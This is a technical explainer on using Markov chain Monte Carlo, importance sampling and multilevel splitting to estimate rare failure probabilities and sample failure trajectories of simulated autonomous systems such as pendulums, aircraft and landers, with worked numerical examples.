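# Markov chain Monte Carlo for sampling failure trajectories: rare-event estimation, domain knowledge and differentiability

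## Rare failures in simulation and what it costs to count them

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of methods for sampling from a probability distribution through a long sequence of small random changes. Engineers use it to test autonomous systems such as driving software, aircraft autopilots and robots. They run the system in a simulator under random wind, sensor noise or traffic to learn how often it fails and what the failures look like. A good system fails so rarely that ordinary random runs find almost no failures. MCMC can devote most of the runs to failures while still accounting for how likely each one is.

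Researchers disagree about how well this works on realistic systems. Their disagreement is hard to follow without a few definitions and a sense of how much computation the plain alternative needs.

### A pendulum and its random pushes

An inverted pendulum is a rod that stands on a pivot, with a motor that applies torque to keep it upright. At every time step, the environment adds a small random torque. The controller that commands the motor is the *system under test*, whose safety the tester wants to measure.

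Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, simulated this system for five seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, with a small neural network as the controller. Each run therefore has 50 random torques. The ordered list of torques is the *disturbance trajectory*, x, and its length is the *dimension*, d. The dimension grows quickly, and six noisy sensor readings at each of 200 steps already make d = 1,200.

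The random torques on this pendulum were typically around 0.1 newton metres and the motor could produce 2, so no single push matters. The rod falls only when many pushes add up to tilt it past about 0.5 radians (29 degrees), where gravity overpowers the motor. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) studied a similar pendulum with 100 torques per run and found two groups of failing sequences, one resembling a constant push to the left and the other a constant push to the right. Each group is a *failure mode*, a separate region of disturbance trajectories that fail in a similar way.

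The *disturbance distribution* p(x) describes how likely each disturbance trajectory is in normal operation. Testers build it from recorded data or expert judgement, and all their results depend on it. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, warn that a gap between the assumed distribution and the real environment could make people overconfident in the system.

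The simulator turns x into a full history of the run. Since x contains all the randomness, the same x always produces the same history. The tester then boils that history down to one number, the *robustness* r(x), which measures how far the run stayed from failure. For the pendulum it can be the limiting angle minus the largest angle that the rod reached. For two aircraft it might be the closest distance between them minus the smallest distance allowed. A run fails when r(x) is zero or less. (Some authors flip the sign and count high scores as failures, which changes nothing of substance.)

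Two more objects follow from these. The *failure probability*, written p with nothing after it, is the share of runs drawn from p(x) that fail. The *failure distribution* is what remains of p(x) after one throws away all the safe runs and rescales the rest to sum to one:

failure distribution at x = p(x) / p if r(x) ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise.

So p is the normalising constant of the failure distribution. The tester can evaluate p(x) and r(x) for any x with one simulation, but is not given p.

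### Three different jobs

*Falsification*, the least ambitious task, means finding a single x that makes the system fail. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish it from the related task of finding the most likely failure. Both are optimisation problems that produce a concrete run an engineer can replay and debug. Such a run is useful early in development, but much less useful for a car in city traffic, where, as Sinha and colleagues point out, showing that some failure exists is trivial. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, add that falsifiers often return exotic scenarios that don't help engineers decide which problem to fix first.

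Sampling the failure distribution is a larger task. The tester needs many failures, each appearing as often as it would among real failures. The tester can then see how many failure modes there are and which are most common. A falsifier that keeps toppling the pendulum to the left has found a real failure, but it may have missed the failures in which the pendulum falls to the right, which could be half of the total.

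The remaining task is to estimate p, the figure that matters for acceptance and certification. Norden and colleagues, for instance, put the failure rate of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, at one in 1,250 miles of simulated highway driving. Failure samples alone don't give this number, because samples from the failure distribution look the same whether failures happen once in a hundred runs or once in a billion.

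Sinha and colleagues' comparison of two simulated rocket designs shows why one might want both failure probabilities and failure samples. Each rocket had to land within 15 metres of a target while 100 random inputs described the wind gusts on the way down. A falsifier would have found one bad landing for each design, which would not have shown which design was safer. The failure probabilities were 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the first rocket and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the second, so neither met the researchers' standard of 10⁻⁵. The failure samples also showed that the second rocket failed in a narrower range of ways, which the probabilities alone could not show.

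### What direct Monte Carlo costs

The obvious way to estimate p is *direct Monte Carlo*, which draws N independent disturbance trajectories from p(x), simulates each one, and divides the number of failures by N.

The error is easy to derive. Each run is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability p, so its variance is p(1 − p). Averaging N independent tosses divides the variance by N, and the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a rare event the absolute error means little, since an error of 0.0001 is superb if p is one in ten and useless if p is one in a million. Dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

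relative error = √((1 − p)/(pN)).

To reduce the relative standard error to ε, the tester needs N = (1 − p)/(pε²) runs. With ε = 10% and small p, that is about 100/p runs, enough to produce about 100 failures on average.

With far fewer runs, the estimate is nearly useless. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) used 50,000 direct Monte Carlo runs on a pendulum with 20 torques and a failure probability of 1.96 × 10⁻⁵. That many runs produce one failure on average, and about 37% of the time they produce none, so the estimate is zero. The formula predicts a relative error of 1.01, and the observed spread over ten trials was 0.99. The agreement was looser on their three other systems (0.36 to 0.88 observed, 0.55 to 0.95 predicted), but ten trials are too few to measure a spread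 precisely.

In the diffusion paper, Delecki and colleagues needed about 1,000 genuine failures from each system as a reference set, which they collected by direct Monte Carlo. They report the computing time as if a single 4.5 GHz processor core had done all the work. The last column scales that time to the 100/p runs that a 10% error requires.

| System | Random inputs (d) | Failure probability | Runs made | Single-core days | Days for 10% error |
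|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 million | 3.5 | 0.08 |
| Road intersection | 96 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 million | 4.2 | 0.35 |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 1,200 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 million | 4.7 | 0.43 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 billion | 520 | 46 |

Counting the lunar lander's failures took 2 billion simulation runs and 520 days of core time. About 1,100 of those runs failed, enough to estimate the failure probability with a 3% relative error. A 10% error would have required only 46 days of core time. Because the runs are independent, using many cores in parallel shortens the wait.

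The F-16 has three times as many random inputs as the lander, but estimating its failure probability takes about a hundredth as much computation. The number of inputs, d, does not appear in the error formula, so it affects direct Monte Carlo only in that longer simulations take longer to run. Direct Monte Carlo also needs no gradients and no knowledge of the system. Its only weakness is rare failures, and any cleverer method has to handle them better without giving up too many of these advantages.

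Each run of these simulators also took only a few hundredths of a second. The racing-car simulator that Sinha and colleagues used took up to a minute. One of their two driving policies failed with a probability of about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, so reducing the error to 10% would take over 10 million runs, or up to 20 years on one core. They stopped at 2 million, which would produce roughly 19 failures and an error near 23%, and they acknowledged that even their "ground truth" was noticeably uncertain.

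### Two corners

Samplers are easier to discuss with an example small enough to solve on paper, such as this one from Sinha and colleagues. Two random inputs, x1 and x2, are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The run fails when |x1| and x2 are both at least 3. A suitable robustness is r(x) = 3 − min(|x1|, x2).

On a sheet of paper with x1 running across and x2 running up, the failures fill two corners, one at the top left and one at the top right. They mimic the pendulum that can fall either way. The chance that a standard normal variable exceeds 3 is 0.00135. The right corner needs this to happen twice, independently, and the left corner is its mirror image, so

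p = 2 × 0.00135² ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.

Direct Monte Carlo would need a little over 27 million runs for a 10% error. (Delecki and colleagues print 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ for this same problem in the diffusion paper. That is about ten times the exact value and presumably a slip.)

Half of the failure distribution lies in each corner. Within a corner, the points cluster near the tip, and the average failing x2 is only 3.28. A gap six standard deviations wide, in which nothing fails, separates the corners. A sampler that makes small moves and accepts only failing points will never cross it.

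### Importance sampling and its weights

Importance sampling is the classic remedy for rare failures. The tester draws runs from a different distribution q(x), the *proposal*, under which failures are common. Each failing run counts as its weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, which corrects for the change of distribution, and every other run counts as 0. The average over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability p as long as q can produce every failure that p(x) allows. The best possible proposal is the failure distribution itself, because every weight would then equal p and a single run would be enough, but writing down that proposal requires knowing p.

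A decent guess can be nearly as good. In the two-corner example, if the tester draws half the runs from a normal distribution centred on (3, 3) and half from one centred on (−3, 3), both with the original spread, a quarter of the runs fail. The variance of the weights implies that a 10% error takes about 1,800 runs instead of 27 million.

Suppose, however, that the tester knows about only the right corner and centres the whole proposal there. The left corner then almost never comes up, and the estimate settles near 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with no sign of a problem in the output. Delecki and colleagues saw a similar failure on the 20-torque pendulum with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a simple proposal to the most dangerous runs so far. The proposal ended up pushing in one direction only, and the estimates were 54% too low on average, with a spread of just 5 percentage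 points across trials.

Having many inputs causes a separate problem. When the inputs are independent, the weight of a run is the product of one factor p(x_t)/q(x_t) per input, so small errors in the factors compound. If the two-corner example had 100 more inputs that don't affect failure, and the otherwise good proposal were off-centre by 0.3 standard deviations in each, every extra input would multiply the average squared weight by e^0.09, or about 1.09. All 100 together would multiply it by about 8,100. The number of runs needed would rise from 1,800 to about 16 million, and most of the advantage over direct Monte Carlo would be lost. With 400 such inputs the scheme would be unusable, because in a typical batch a handful of runs would have enormous weights, the rest would contribute almost nothing, and the estimate would jump whenever another heavily weighted run appeared.

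Delecki and colleagues describe this effect when they write that the variance of importance sampling grows "roughly exponentially" with dimension, as do Norden and colleagues when they call likelihood ratios "numerically unstable" in high dimensions. The growth comes from the proposal's mismatch on each input, so a proposal that fits every input closely avoids most of it, but such a proposal is hard to find for an aircraft simulation with 1,200 inputs.

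### The claim against MCMC

MCMC sidesteps the search for a proposal that covers all failures at once. It moves from one disturbance trajectory to a slightly different one and needs only the ratio of their probabilities, from which the unknown p cancels. That ought to suit problems where importance weights break down. Delecki and colleagues, in the paper with the 20-torque pendulum, are nonetheless sceptical. MCMC approaches to failure sampling, they write, are "generally only feasible in low-dimensional problems"; they may need domain knowledge to perform well, or may need a differentiable system under test in order to scale to larger problems. (A system is differentiable when one can compute how robustness responds to a tiny change in each disturbance.)

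This claim is one sentence in a related-work section, which cites Norden and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues in support. No experiment in the paper tests it. The paper compares its method with direct Monte Carlo, the cross-entropy method and a reinforcement-learning approach, none of which is an MCMC sampler.

The same Stanford group had been making versions of this criticism for a while. In 2023 Delecki and colleagues wrote that existing importance-sampling and MCMC approaches were applicable only in low-dimensional spaces and relied on ad-hoc modifications. The diffusion paper repeats the point about low dimensions and adds the one about domain knowledge, applying both to importance sampling and MCMC alike. But in an earlier survey, Corso and colleagues wrote that multilevel splitting, a method built on MCMC, "scales better to larger dimensions" than the cross-entropy method. That survey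 shares two authors with the 2023 paper.

The conflict may come partly from the comparison, since a method can scale better than the cross-entropy method and still scale badly. It also comes partly from the sentence's vagueness about how many inputs count as low. In one of the two papers the sentence cites, Sinha and colleagues applied an MCMC sampler to the rocket with 100 inputs.

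## How a Markov chain samples failure trajectories

An MCMC sampler holds one failing run at a time. It simulates a changed version of that run, then either moves to the new run or keeps the current one. How well this works for a given system depends mostly on how the sampler changes the run.

### The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm

Suppose the tester already has one disturbance trajectory x that makes the system fail. Let f(x) equal p(x) if x fails and 0 if x is safe. This is the failure distribution before anyone divides it by the failure probability p. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, the standard form of MCMC, repeats four steps:

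1. Draw a candidate x′ from the proposal q(x → x′), the rule that says how likely each candidate is when the chain stands at x.
2. Simulate the system under x′ and compute r(x′), which settles whether f(x′) is p(x′) or 0.
3. Compute the acceptance ratio A = f(x′) q(x′ → x) / [f(x) q(x → x′)].
4. Move to x′ with probability min(1, A) and otherwise stay at x. Record the chain's position as the next sample, even if it has not changed.

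The two q terms correct for proposals that lead from x to x′ more easily than back again. Dividing f by the failure probability p would divide the top and bottom of A by the same number, so p cancels and the tester can use the unnormalised f. The repeats in step 4 give the proper weight to failures that are hard to reach and equally hard to leave.

The proof that this samples the right distribution takes a few lines. Write π(x) = f(x)/p for the failure distribution, and take two different failing trajectories x and x′. If the chain is already distributed according to π, the probability that it stands at x, proposes x′ and accepts is

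π(x) q(x → x′) min(1, A) = (1/p) × min[ f(x) q(x → x′), f(x′) q(x′ → x) ].

Swapping x and x′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the flow from x to x′ equals the flow from x′ to x. This property is called *detailed balance*. If a million chains were distributed according to the failure distribution, the flows between every pair of points would cancel, and the chains' distribution would not change.

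Detailed balance guarantees only that a chain with the right distribution keeps it. To reach that distribution from an arbitrary start, the chain must also be able to move from any failure to any other in some number of steps. A proposal with Gaussian steps meets this condition in theory, even in the two-corner example, because a jump of six standard deviations is possible. But such a jump is so unlikely that it may not happen in a run of practical length.

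In failure sampling, a safe candidate has f(x′) = 0, so A = 0 and the chain always rejects it at step 3. The tester runs a complete simulation but gets only another copy of the current trajectory.

### Random walks and the autoregressive move

The simplest proposal adds noise to every input of the disturbance trajectory: x′ = x + bz, where the entries of z are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution and b sets the step size. A step from x to x′ is as likely to be proposed as the reverse step, so the q terms cancel. A failing candidate then has A = p(x′)/p(x).

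Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, give this algorithm for testing autonomous systems, with steps drawn from p(x) itself. The chain moves to a candidate only if the candidate fails and is not too improbable compared with the current run. Their pseudocode simulates the candidate before it checks the probabilities. Checking the probabilities first gives the same chain with less computation, because comparing p(x′) with p(x) needs no simulation.

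The probability test becomes a serious obstacle when a run has many inputs, because adding noise to all of them nearly always makes the whole sequence less likely. With 100 standard normal inputs and b = 0.3, the test rejects about 86% of candidates from a typical starting point, even before checking them for failure. If the noise were as wide as p(x), about three candidates in a million would pass.

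A small change removes this test. The *autoregressive move* shrinks the current trajectory slightly before adding the noise:

x′ = √(1 − b²) x + bz.

If x is standard normal, each entry of x′ has variance (1 − b²) + b² = 1, so x′ is standard normal too. The correlation between x and x′ is √(1 − b²) in either order, so their joint distribution is symmetric and p(x) q(x → x′) = p(x′) q(x′ → x). These terms cancel in the acceptance ratio, leaving only the failure test, so A is 1 if the candidate fails and 0 if it is safe.

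Statisticians know this as the preconditioned Crank-Nicolson method. Cotter, Roberts and colleagues (2012), in *MCMC Methods for Functions*, presented it as a slight modification of the random walk. *Proposals which speed-up function-space MCMC* (2012) states the underlying principle that if a proposal is in detailed balance with the starting distribution, the acceptance ratio depends only on the new information, which here is whether the trajectory fails.

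The move requires p(x) to be Gaussian, which is a mild restriction. If an input follows another known distribution, the tester can usually generate it from a number drawn from a standard normal distribution and apply the move to that number instead.

### One step in the corner

In the two-corner example, a run fails when |x1| and x2 are both at least 3. If the chain is at (3.2, 3.4) and b = 0.3, the autoregressive move first shrinks the point to (3.05, 3.24) and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each input. The new x1 stays above 3 with probability 57% and the new x2 with probability 79%. Both happen 45% of the time. Otherwise, the simulation returns a safe run and the chain stays where it is.

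Suppose the candidate is (3.5, 3.3). It fails, so the autoregressive chain moves there. A random walk that proposed the same point would accept it only 51% of the time, because it is about half as probable as the current point, (3.2, 3.4). The autoregressive chain doesn't need this correction because its proposal already includes a pull from the current point towards the origin.

With b = 0.05 the candidate fails 99.996% of the time, but it is so close to the old run that it adds little new information. With b = 0.8 only 1% of candidates fail, but those that do differ substantially from the old run. With b = 1 the candidate is drawn from p(x) independently of the old run, so it fails with probability 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, as in direct Monte Carlo.

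Independent redraws work better from a proposal q(x) under which failures are common. The acceptance ratio for a failing candidate is then w(x′)/w(x), where w = p/q is the importance weight from the previous section. Unusually large weights are still a problem, because they now stall the chain. A chain that lands on a run with 100 times the usual weight will stay there for about 100 steps. Delecki and colleagues use this move within the method they offer as an alternative to MCMC. At each iteration, they update a set of trajectories with one Metropolis-Hastings step and then refit q to the result.

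The value of b can also vary. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*, use *elliptical slice sampling*, which sets the candidate to x cos θ + z sin θ. This is the autoregressive move with b = sin θ. As θ goes through a full circle, the candidate traces an ellipse through the current run, and the sampler picks a random point from the parts of the ellipse in the target region.

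For a linear system with linear safety limits, a formula gives those parts of the ellipse, and the sampler never rejects a sample. No such formula exists for a black-box robot, so Scher and colleagues simulate points on the ellipse, fit a curve to their robustness, and find where the curve crosses the threshold. This requires robustness to vary continuously with the disturbances, and it replaces rejected simulations with the ones needed to fit the curve.

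### Shooting moves from chemical physics

Chemists had a similar problem before safety testers did. A molecule may stay in one shape for a very long time and then change quickly to another, and chemists want to observe the change. In *transition path sampling*, they run a Markov chain over whole trajectories that start in one state and end in the other. *Transition Path Sampling for Rare Events in Non-Markovian Open Quantum Systems* (2026) describes each path by its sequence of random noise and restricts the noise distribution to the sequences that produce the transition. This is the same as the failure distribution, with the transition in place of the failure.

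The classic proposal in transition path sampling is the *shooting move*. The sampler selects a point along the old trajectory, changes the momentum there, and simulates forwards and backwards in time from that point (Falkner and Coretti, 2024, *Revisiting Shooting Point Monte Carlo Methods for Transition Path Sampling*).

Few driving or flight simulators can run backwards, but the forward half of the idea still works. For the pendulum with 50 torques, a tester could keep the first 30 and redraw the last 20 from p(x). The new run keeps the tilt built up by step 30, so it is far more likely to fall than a run from scratch. If the torques are independent and the tester chooses the cutting point independently of the current run, this move also preserves p(x), and the chain accepts every candidate that fails. The cutting point must sometimes be the beginning, or the first torque would never change.

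More elaborate proposals make the acceptance ratio easier to get wrong. Falkner and Coretti examined methods in which each shooting point depends on the previous one, and found that two published variants needed amended acceptance rules. A chain with the wrong rule still produces plausible-looking failures, but in the wrong proportions.

Both kinds of move rely on similar noise producing similar runs, which doesn't always happen. In *Preserving Correlations Between Trajectories for Efficient Path Sampling*, Gingrich and Geissler (2015) simulated a fluid of 400 particles twice, from the same start and with strongly correlated noise, and the two runs still drifted apart exponentially fast. In a system this chaotic, even a small b can turn a failure into an unrelated run.

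Their other test system was a model magnet, a grid of 1,600 spins that each point up or down. Correlated random numbers did not keep two runs similar there either, until Gingrich and Geissler changed how the simulator used them. In the original scheme, a random number determined whether the simulator flipped a spin. In the new one, it determined whether the simulator pushed the spin up or down. The magnet's statistical behavior stayed the same, but runs with similar random numbers now stayed close for the whole simulation. A sampler's performance can therefore depend on how the simulator uses its random numbers, which simulator authors rarely think about.

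### How many samples a chain is worth

Consecutive samples resemble each other, so 10,000 samples from a chain carry less information than 10,000 independent failures. The *autocorrelation* ρ_k is the correlation between the values of some quantity k steps apart. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent samples that would estimate the quantity's average equally well:

effective sample size = n / (1 + 2(ρ_1 + ρ_2 + ρ_3 + …)).

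When the autocorrelation shrinks by a constant factor ρ at each step, the effective sample size of n samples simplifies to n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For ρ = 0.9, 10,000 correlated samples estimate a mean about as precisely as 526 independent ones.

To see how the step size b affects the chain, we can add a third standard normal input x3 that has no effect on failure to the two-corner example. For simplicity, we assume that a candidate proposed from any point in the chain has the same chance a of failing as one proposed from (3.2, 3.4). With probability a, the chain replaces x3 with √(1 − b²) x3 plus noise, and otherwise x3 stays the same. The correlation between successive values of x3 is therefore ρ = 1 − a(1 − √(1 − b²)).

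| Step size b | Candidates that fail | ρ for x3 | Effective samples of x3 from 10,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.996% | 0.9987 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 45% | 0.979 | 105 |
| 0.8 | 1.0% | 0.996 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.00036% | 0.999996 | 0.02 |

The chain with the highest acceptance rate is nearly the worst. The step size doesn't have to be exactly optimal, though, since b = 0.4 accepts only 27% of candidates and still yields 112 effective samples. The real acceptance rate varies from point to point (for b = 0.3 it averages a little over a third across the corner), so the table is only a guide to the trade-off. *Precision shooting* (2008) gives a rule of thumb of roughly 40% acceptance for molecular paths.

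Direct Monte Carlo would produce 0.036 failures on average from 10,000 simulations, so a well-tuned chain collects typical failures thousands of times faster. The figure in the bottom row is half the direct Monte Carlo figure. A chain of independent redraws finds exactly the same failures as direct Monte Carlo but repeats each one a random number of times, which adds noise.

Effective sample size can differ between quantities measured on the same chain. Failing values of x1 occupy a much narrower band than the values of x3, so small steps cover the band sooner, and the chain with b = 0.05 gives several times as many effective samples of x1 as of x3. A more serious problem is that all these figures describe movement within the right-hand corner. A chain that never visits the left-hand corner can still have a high effective sample size for every quantity the tester thinks to check.

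Stoltz, in *Path Sampling with Stochastic Dynamics*, found the same trade-off in a simulation of 16 particles. Two of them formed a molecule that had to stretch across an energy barrier within 500 time steps. With the highest barrier, shooting moves had an acceptance rate of 15%. Redrawing the noise at a single time step raised the rate to 81%, but overall features of the paths, such as when the molecule stretched, changed slowly. The autoregressive move with b = 0.6 had a rate of 33% and was the most efficient overall. Stoltz tested only this system and did little tuning of b.

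The first samples need separate treatment because they depend on where the chain started. Suppose a falsifier has found the failure (6, 6). It is a genuine failure, but its probability density is about 500 billion times lower than that of the corner's tip at (3, 3). The autoregressive move shrinks the point by 4.6% per step when b = 0.3, and after about 13 steps the chain is among typical failures. With b = 0.05 the same journey takes nearly 500 steps. Testers discard this opening stretch, the *burn-in*. (Scher and colleagues use the word for something else, the samples they skip between the ones they keep.)

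Lipkis and Agogino try to avoid burn-in by starting the chain from the most likely failure, which they find by reinforcement learning. The chain then doesn't need many steps to move away from a very improbable failure, but it still needs some burn-in when there are many inputs, because the most likely failure is itself unusual. In the example, it has x3 exactly at zero. With 100 irrelevant inputs, it would have all 100 at zero, which never happens in real failures, so the chain would need some time to return those inputs to their ordinary noise.

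### Softening the failure boundary

The chain described so far must start from a failing run. Among safe runs f is zero everywhere, so the acceptance ratio is undefined and nothing guides the chain toward failure. The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which replaces the abrupt change from 0 to 1 at the failure boundary with a weight that falls gradually as the run becomes safer. The chain then samples p(x) times this weight.

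In their 2023 paper, Delecki and colleagues weighted runs with a Gaussian curve. Up to a constant, a failing run has weight 1 and a safe run at distance r from failure has weight exp(−r²/2ε), where ε sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose ε = 0.01 for the pendulum, which fails at a tilt of 0.5 radians. If the current run comes within 0.5 radians of failure and a candidate comes within 0.45, the candidate has almost eleven times the weight. With the autoregressive move, the acceptance ratio is the ratio of the weights, so the chain always accepts this candidate but would accept the reverse move only 9% of the time. The chain therefore drifts towards failure even before it has sampled one.

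With smoothing, some of the samples are safe. Delecki and colleagues illustrate smoothing with a single standard normal input that causes failure above 5 or below −5. In this case, one can calculate the share of samples that are failures exactly, and it falls from half with ε = 0.01 to only 8% with ε = 0.1, the top of the range they recommend. In their experiments, which used a gradient-based sampler, 98% of the samples were failures for the pendulum, 78% for a car approaching a pedestrian, and 16% for a lunar lander. Some of the lander's safe samples may have come from chains that had not yet reached the failure region, rather than from smoothing.

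The tester can discard the safe samples. With the Gaussian weight, the remaining samples follow the true failure distribution because every failing run has the same weight. The later method of Delecki and colleagues instead uses a logistic curve, 1/(1 + exp(r/β)) with β = 0.01. This weight is one half at the boundary and approaches 1 only for deeper failures, so the remaining samples slightly under-represent failures close to the boundary. Reweighting corrects this. A softer boundary makes failures easier to reach but wastes more samples, so any setting is a compromise.

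### The constant that cancelled

The chain's samples alone don't give the failure probability p, however long the chain runs, because p cancels out of the acceptance ratio. Lipkis and Agogino call estimating p from such samples a "subtle challenge".

The acceptance rate cannot substitute for p, because the two are equal only at b = 1, where the chain becomes direct Monte Carlo. In the two-corner example, the acceptance rate from (3.2, 3.4) is 45% with b = 0.3 and 1% with b = 0.8, while p is 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ in both cases. To recover p from a chain that moves in smaller steps, the tester has to link the failure distribution to another distribution whose normalising constant is known. The natural choice is p(x), whose constant is 1.

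## From failure samples to a failure probability

Suppose that in the two-corner example one run in ten comes within 2.24 units of failure, one in ten of those comes within 1.53, and so on until the distance reaches zero. Multiplying these fractions gives the failure probability. No single fraction is small, so a tester can estimate each one with a modest number of runs. *Multilevel splitting* is an algorithm that does this, using MCMC to generate the runs for every fraction after the first.

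*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces the idea to work in the 1950s on the transmission of particles and the shapes of polymer molecules.

### Lowering the threshold

The tester chooses a number of runs N, a share α and a number of MCMC steps T. The algorithm then goes as follows:

1. Draw N disturbance trajectories from p(x) and simulate each one.
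2. Sort the runs by robustness and set a threshold L that the most dangerous share α of them pass, meaning that r(x) ≤ L. If L is zero or less, go to step 5.
3. Discard the other runs and copy the survivors at random until there are N runs again.
4. Move every copy by T Metropolis-Hastings steps, rejecting any candidate with robustness above L. Return to step 2.
5. Count the share s of the current runs that fail. If the algorithm has set K thresholds, the estimate of the failure probability is α^K × s.

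Step 4 uses the chain from the previous section, with "passes the threshold" in place of "fails". The survivors already follow the distribution that the chain samples, apart from a small error in the threshold, so the chain needs no burn-in. It also doesn't need a falsifier to find the first failure. When the algorithm stops, the failing runs among the last N are samples from the failure distribution, so the tester gets both the probability and the failures from the same simulations.

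Without step 4, the N runs would be copies of a few survivors, and none would ever be more dangerous than the worst of the original runs.

The tester can't know in advance which value of r one run in ten will pass, so step 2 sets it from the runs themselves. Cérou and Guyader proved, under mild conditions, that the penalty for using the same runs to set a threshold and to estimate a probability vanishes as N grows. The adaptive version is then as precise as one with fixed thresholds in the best positions, where the same share of runs passes each one. The only extra computation is the sorting.

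Engineers usually call the method subset simulation, after Au and Beck's *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001). Mathematicians call it adaptive multilevel splitting, after Cérou and Guyader's *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting for Rare Event Analysis* (2007). *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (López and Azarbahram, 2026) describes adaptive splitting as setting the thresholds from a ranking of the current runs, and subset simulation as using MCMC to sample inside each threshold. One algorithm can do both, and Cérou and Guyader treat the two names as synonyms.

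Implementations differ more in how many runs they keep. Cérou and Guyader suggest keeping three quarters, and Sinha and colleagues kept nine tenths when they used splitting as a baseline. When the share is this large, each round's estimate of it is accurate, but the algorithm needs many rounds. Norden and colleagues point out that discarding more runs per round reduces the number of rounds and lets more simulations run in parallel. Their pseudocode moves only the new copies and leaves the survivors unchanged, which saves simulations when most runs survive.

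### The two corners in five levels

For the two-corner example with N = 1,000, α = 0.1 and T = 10, a table of the normal distribution gives the ideal thresholds. A run has robustness L or less when |x1| and x2 are both at least 3 − L, so the probability of such a run is the failure probability calculated with 3 − L in place of 3.

| Threshold on r | Share that passes | Probability of getting this far | Simulations so far |
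|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 1.53 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 11,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 21,000 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 31,000 |
| 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 41,000 |
| 0 (failure) | 0.36 | 0.0000036 | 51,000 |

The first 1,000 runs come directly from p(x). Each of the five thresholds then requires 1,000 × 10 simulations, bringing the total to 51,000. In a real run, the thresholds would vary slightly around these values.

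To find the error, suppose first that all samples are independent, both within a level and between levels. Each share is then a direct Monte Carlo estimate, with relative variance (1 − α)/(αN) = 0.009. When we multiply independent estimates, their relative variances add, to a good approximation. Five levels contribute 0.045 and the last share another 0.0017, for a total of 0.047. The relative error is the square root of this total, about 22%. Direct Monte Carlo would need nearly 6 million runs to reach the same error, about 115 times as many.

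The version that keeps a large share of the runs each round does somewhat better in theory. Sinha and colleagues used splitting with 920 runs on this problem, discarded 10% per round and moved only the replacements. That takes about 119 rounds and 110,000 simulations, for which the same formula gives an error of 12%. The five-level scheme would need about 166,000 simulations to match that error.

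### Copies that resemble their parents

The samples are not independent, however. At each level of the example, 100 survivors produce 1,000 copies. If ten MCMC steps don't move the copies far enough from where they started, the next share is estimated from closer to 100 distinct runs than 1,000.

Cérou and Guyader's formula separates the two sources of error. For large N,

N × relative variance = K(1 − α)/α + (1 − s)/s + memory terms.

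(The printed formula has K − 1 instead of K. This looks like a mistake, since the paper's more general expression gives K.) The first two terms are the independent-sample error from above. The memory terms measure how much a copy's chance of reaching failure still depends on the survivor it came from. They are averages of squares, so they are never negative, and no choice of MCMC moves can bring the error below 22%. They are zero only if every copy is completely independent of the survivor it came from.

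No general rule gives the size of the memory terms. Suppose, for illustration, that they quadruple the variance. The error in the example then rises from 22% to 43%, so an estimate of half the true probability would not be unusual. Getting back to 22% would take four times as many runs, or about 204,000 simulations. Direct Monte Carlo would still need 29 times as many to reach the same error.

A copy can stay correlated with its parent in some ways without harming the estimate. In the three-input version of the example, x3 has no influence on failure. After ten steps with b = 0.3, the correlation between a copy's x3 and its parent's is still about 0.81, but this does not affect the estimated probability. However, many of the final failures will have similar values of x3, so a tester can have a good estimate of p but a poor picture of how the failures vary.

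### Replacing the thresholds with a slope

Splitting treats a run just above the threshold as worthless and a run just below it as fully acceptable. Sinha and colleagues use a gradual version, much like the smoothing in the previous section. Write r⁺(x) for the larger of r(x) and zero, which is the distance from failure for a safe run and zero for a failing one. The *exponentially tilted* densities are

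g_k(x) = p(x) × exp(−β_k r⁺(x)), with 0 = β_0 < β_1 < β_2 < … < β_K.

When β = 0, this is p(x). As β grows, safe runs lose weight while failing runs keep all of theirs. At β = 2, a run one unit from failure has 14% of its original weight, and at β = 10 it has almost none.

Let Z_k be the normalising constant of g_k, with Z_0 = 1. Failing runs have total weight p under every g_k, so a fraction p/Z_K of the samples from g_K are expected to fail. The tester can estimate this fraction by counting failures, and multiplying it by Z_K gives an estimate of p. Z_K is the product of the ratios Z_1/Z_0, Z_2/Z_1 and so on up to Z_K/Z_{K-1}, which replace the shares used in splitting.

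The tester could estimate each ratio by taking samples from the old density and averaging their change in weight. *Bridge sampling* uses samples from both densities:

Z_k / Z_(k−1) = [average of √(g_k/g_(k−1)) over samples from g_(k−1)] / [average of √(g_(k−1)/g_k) over samples from g_k].

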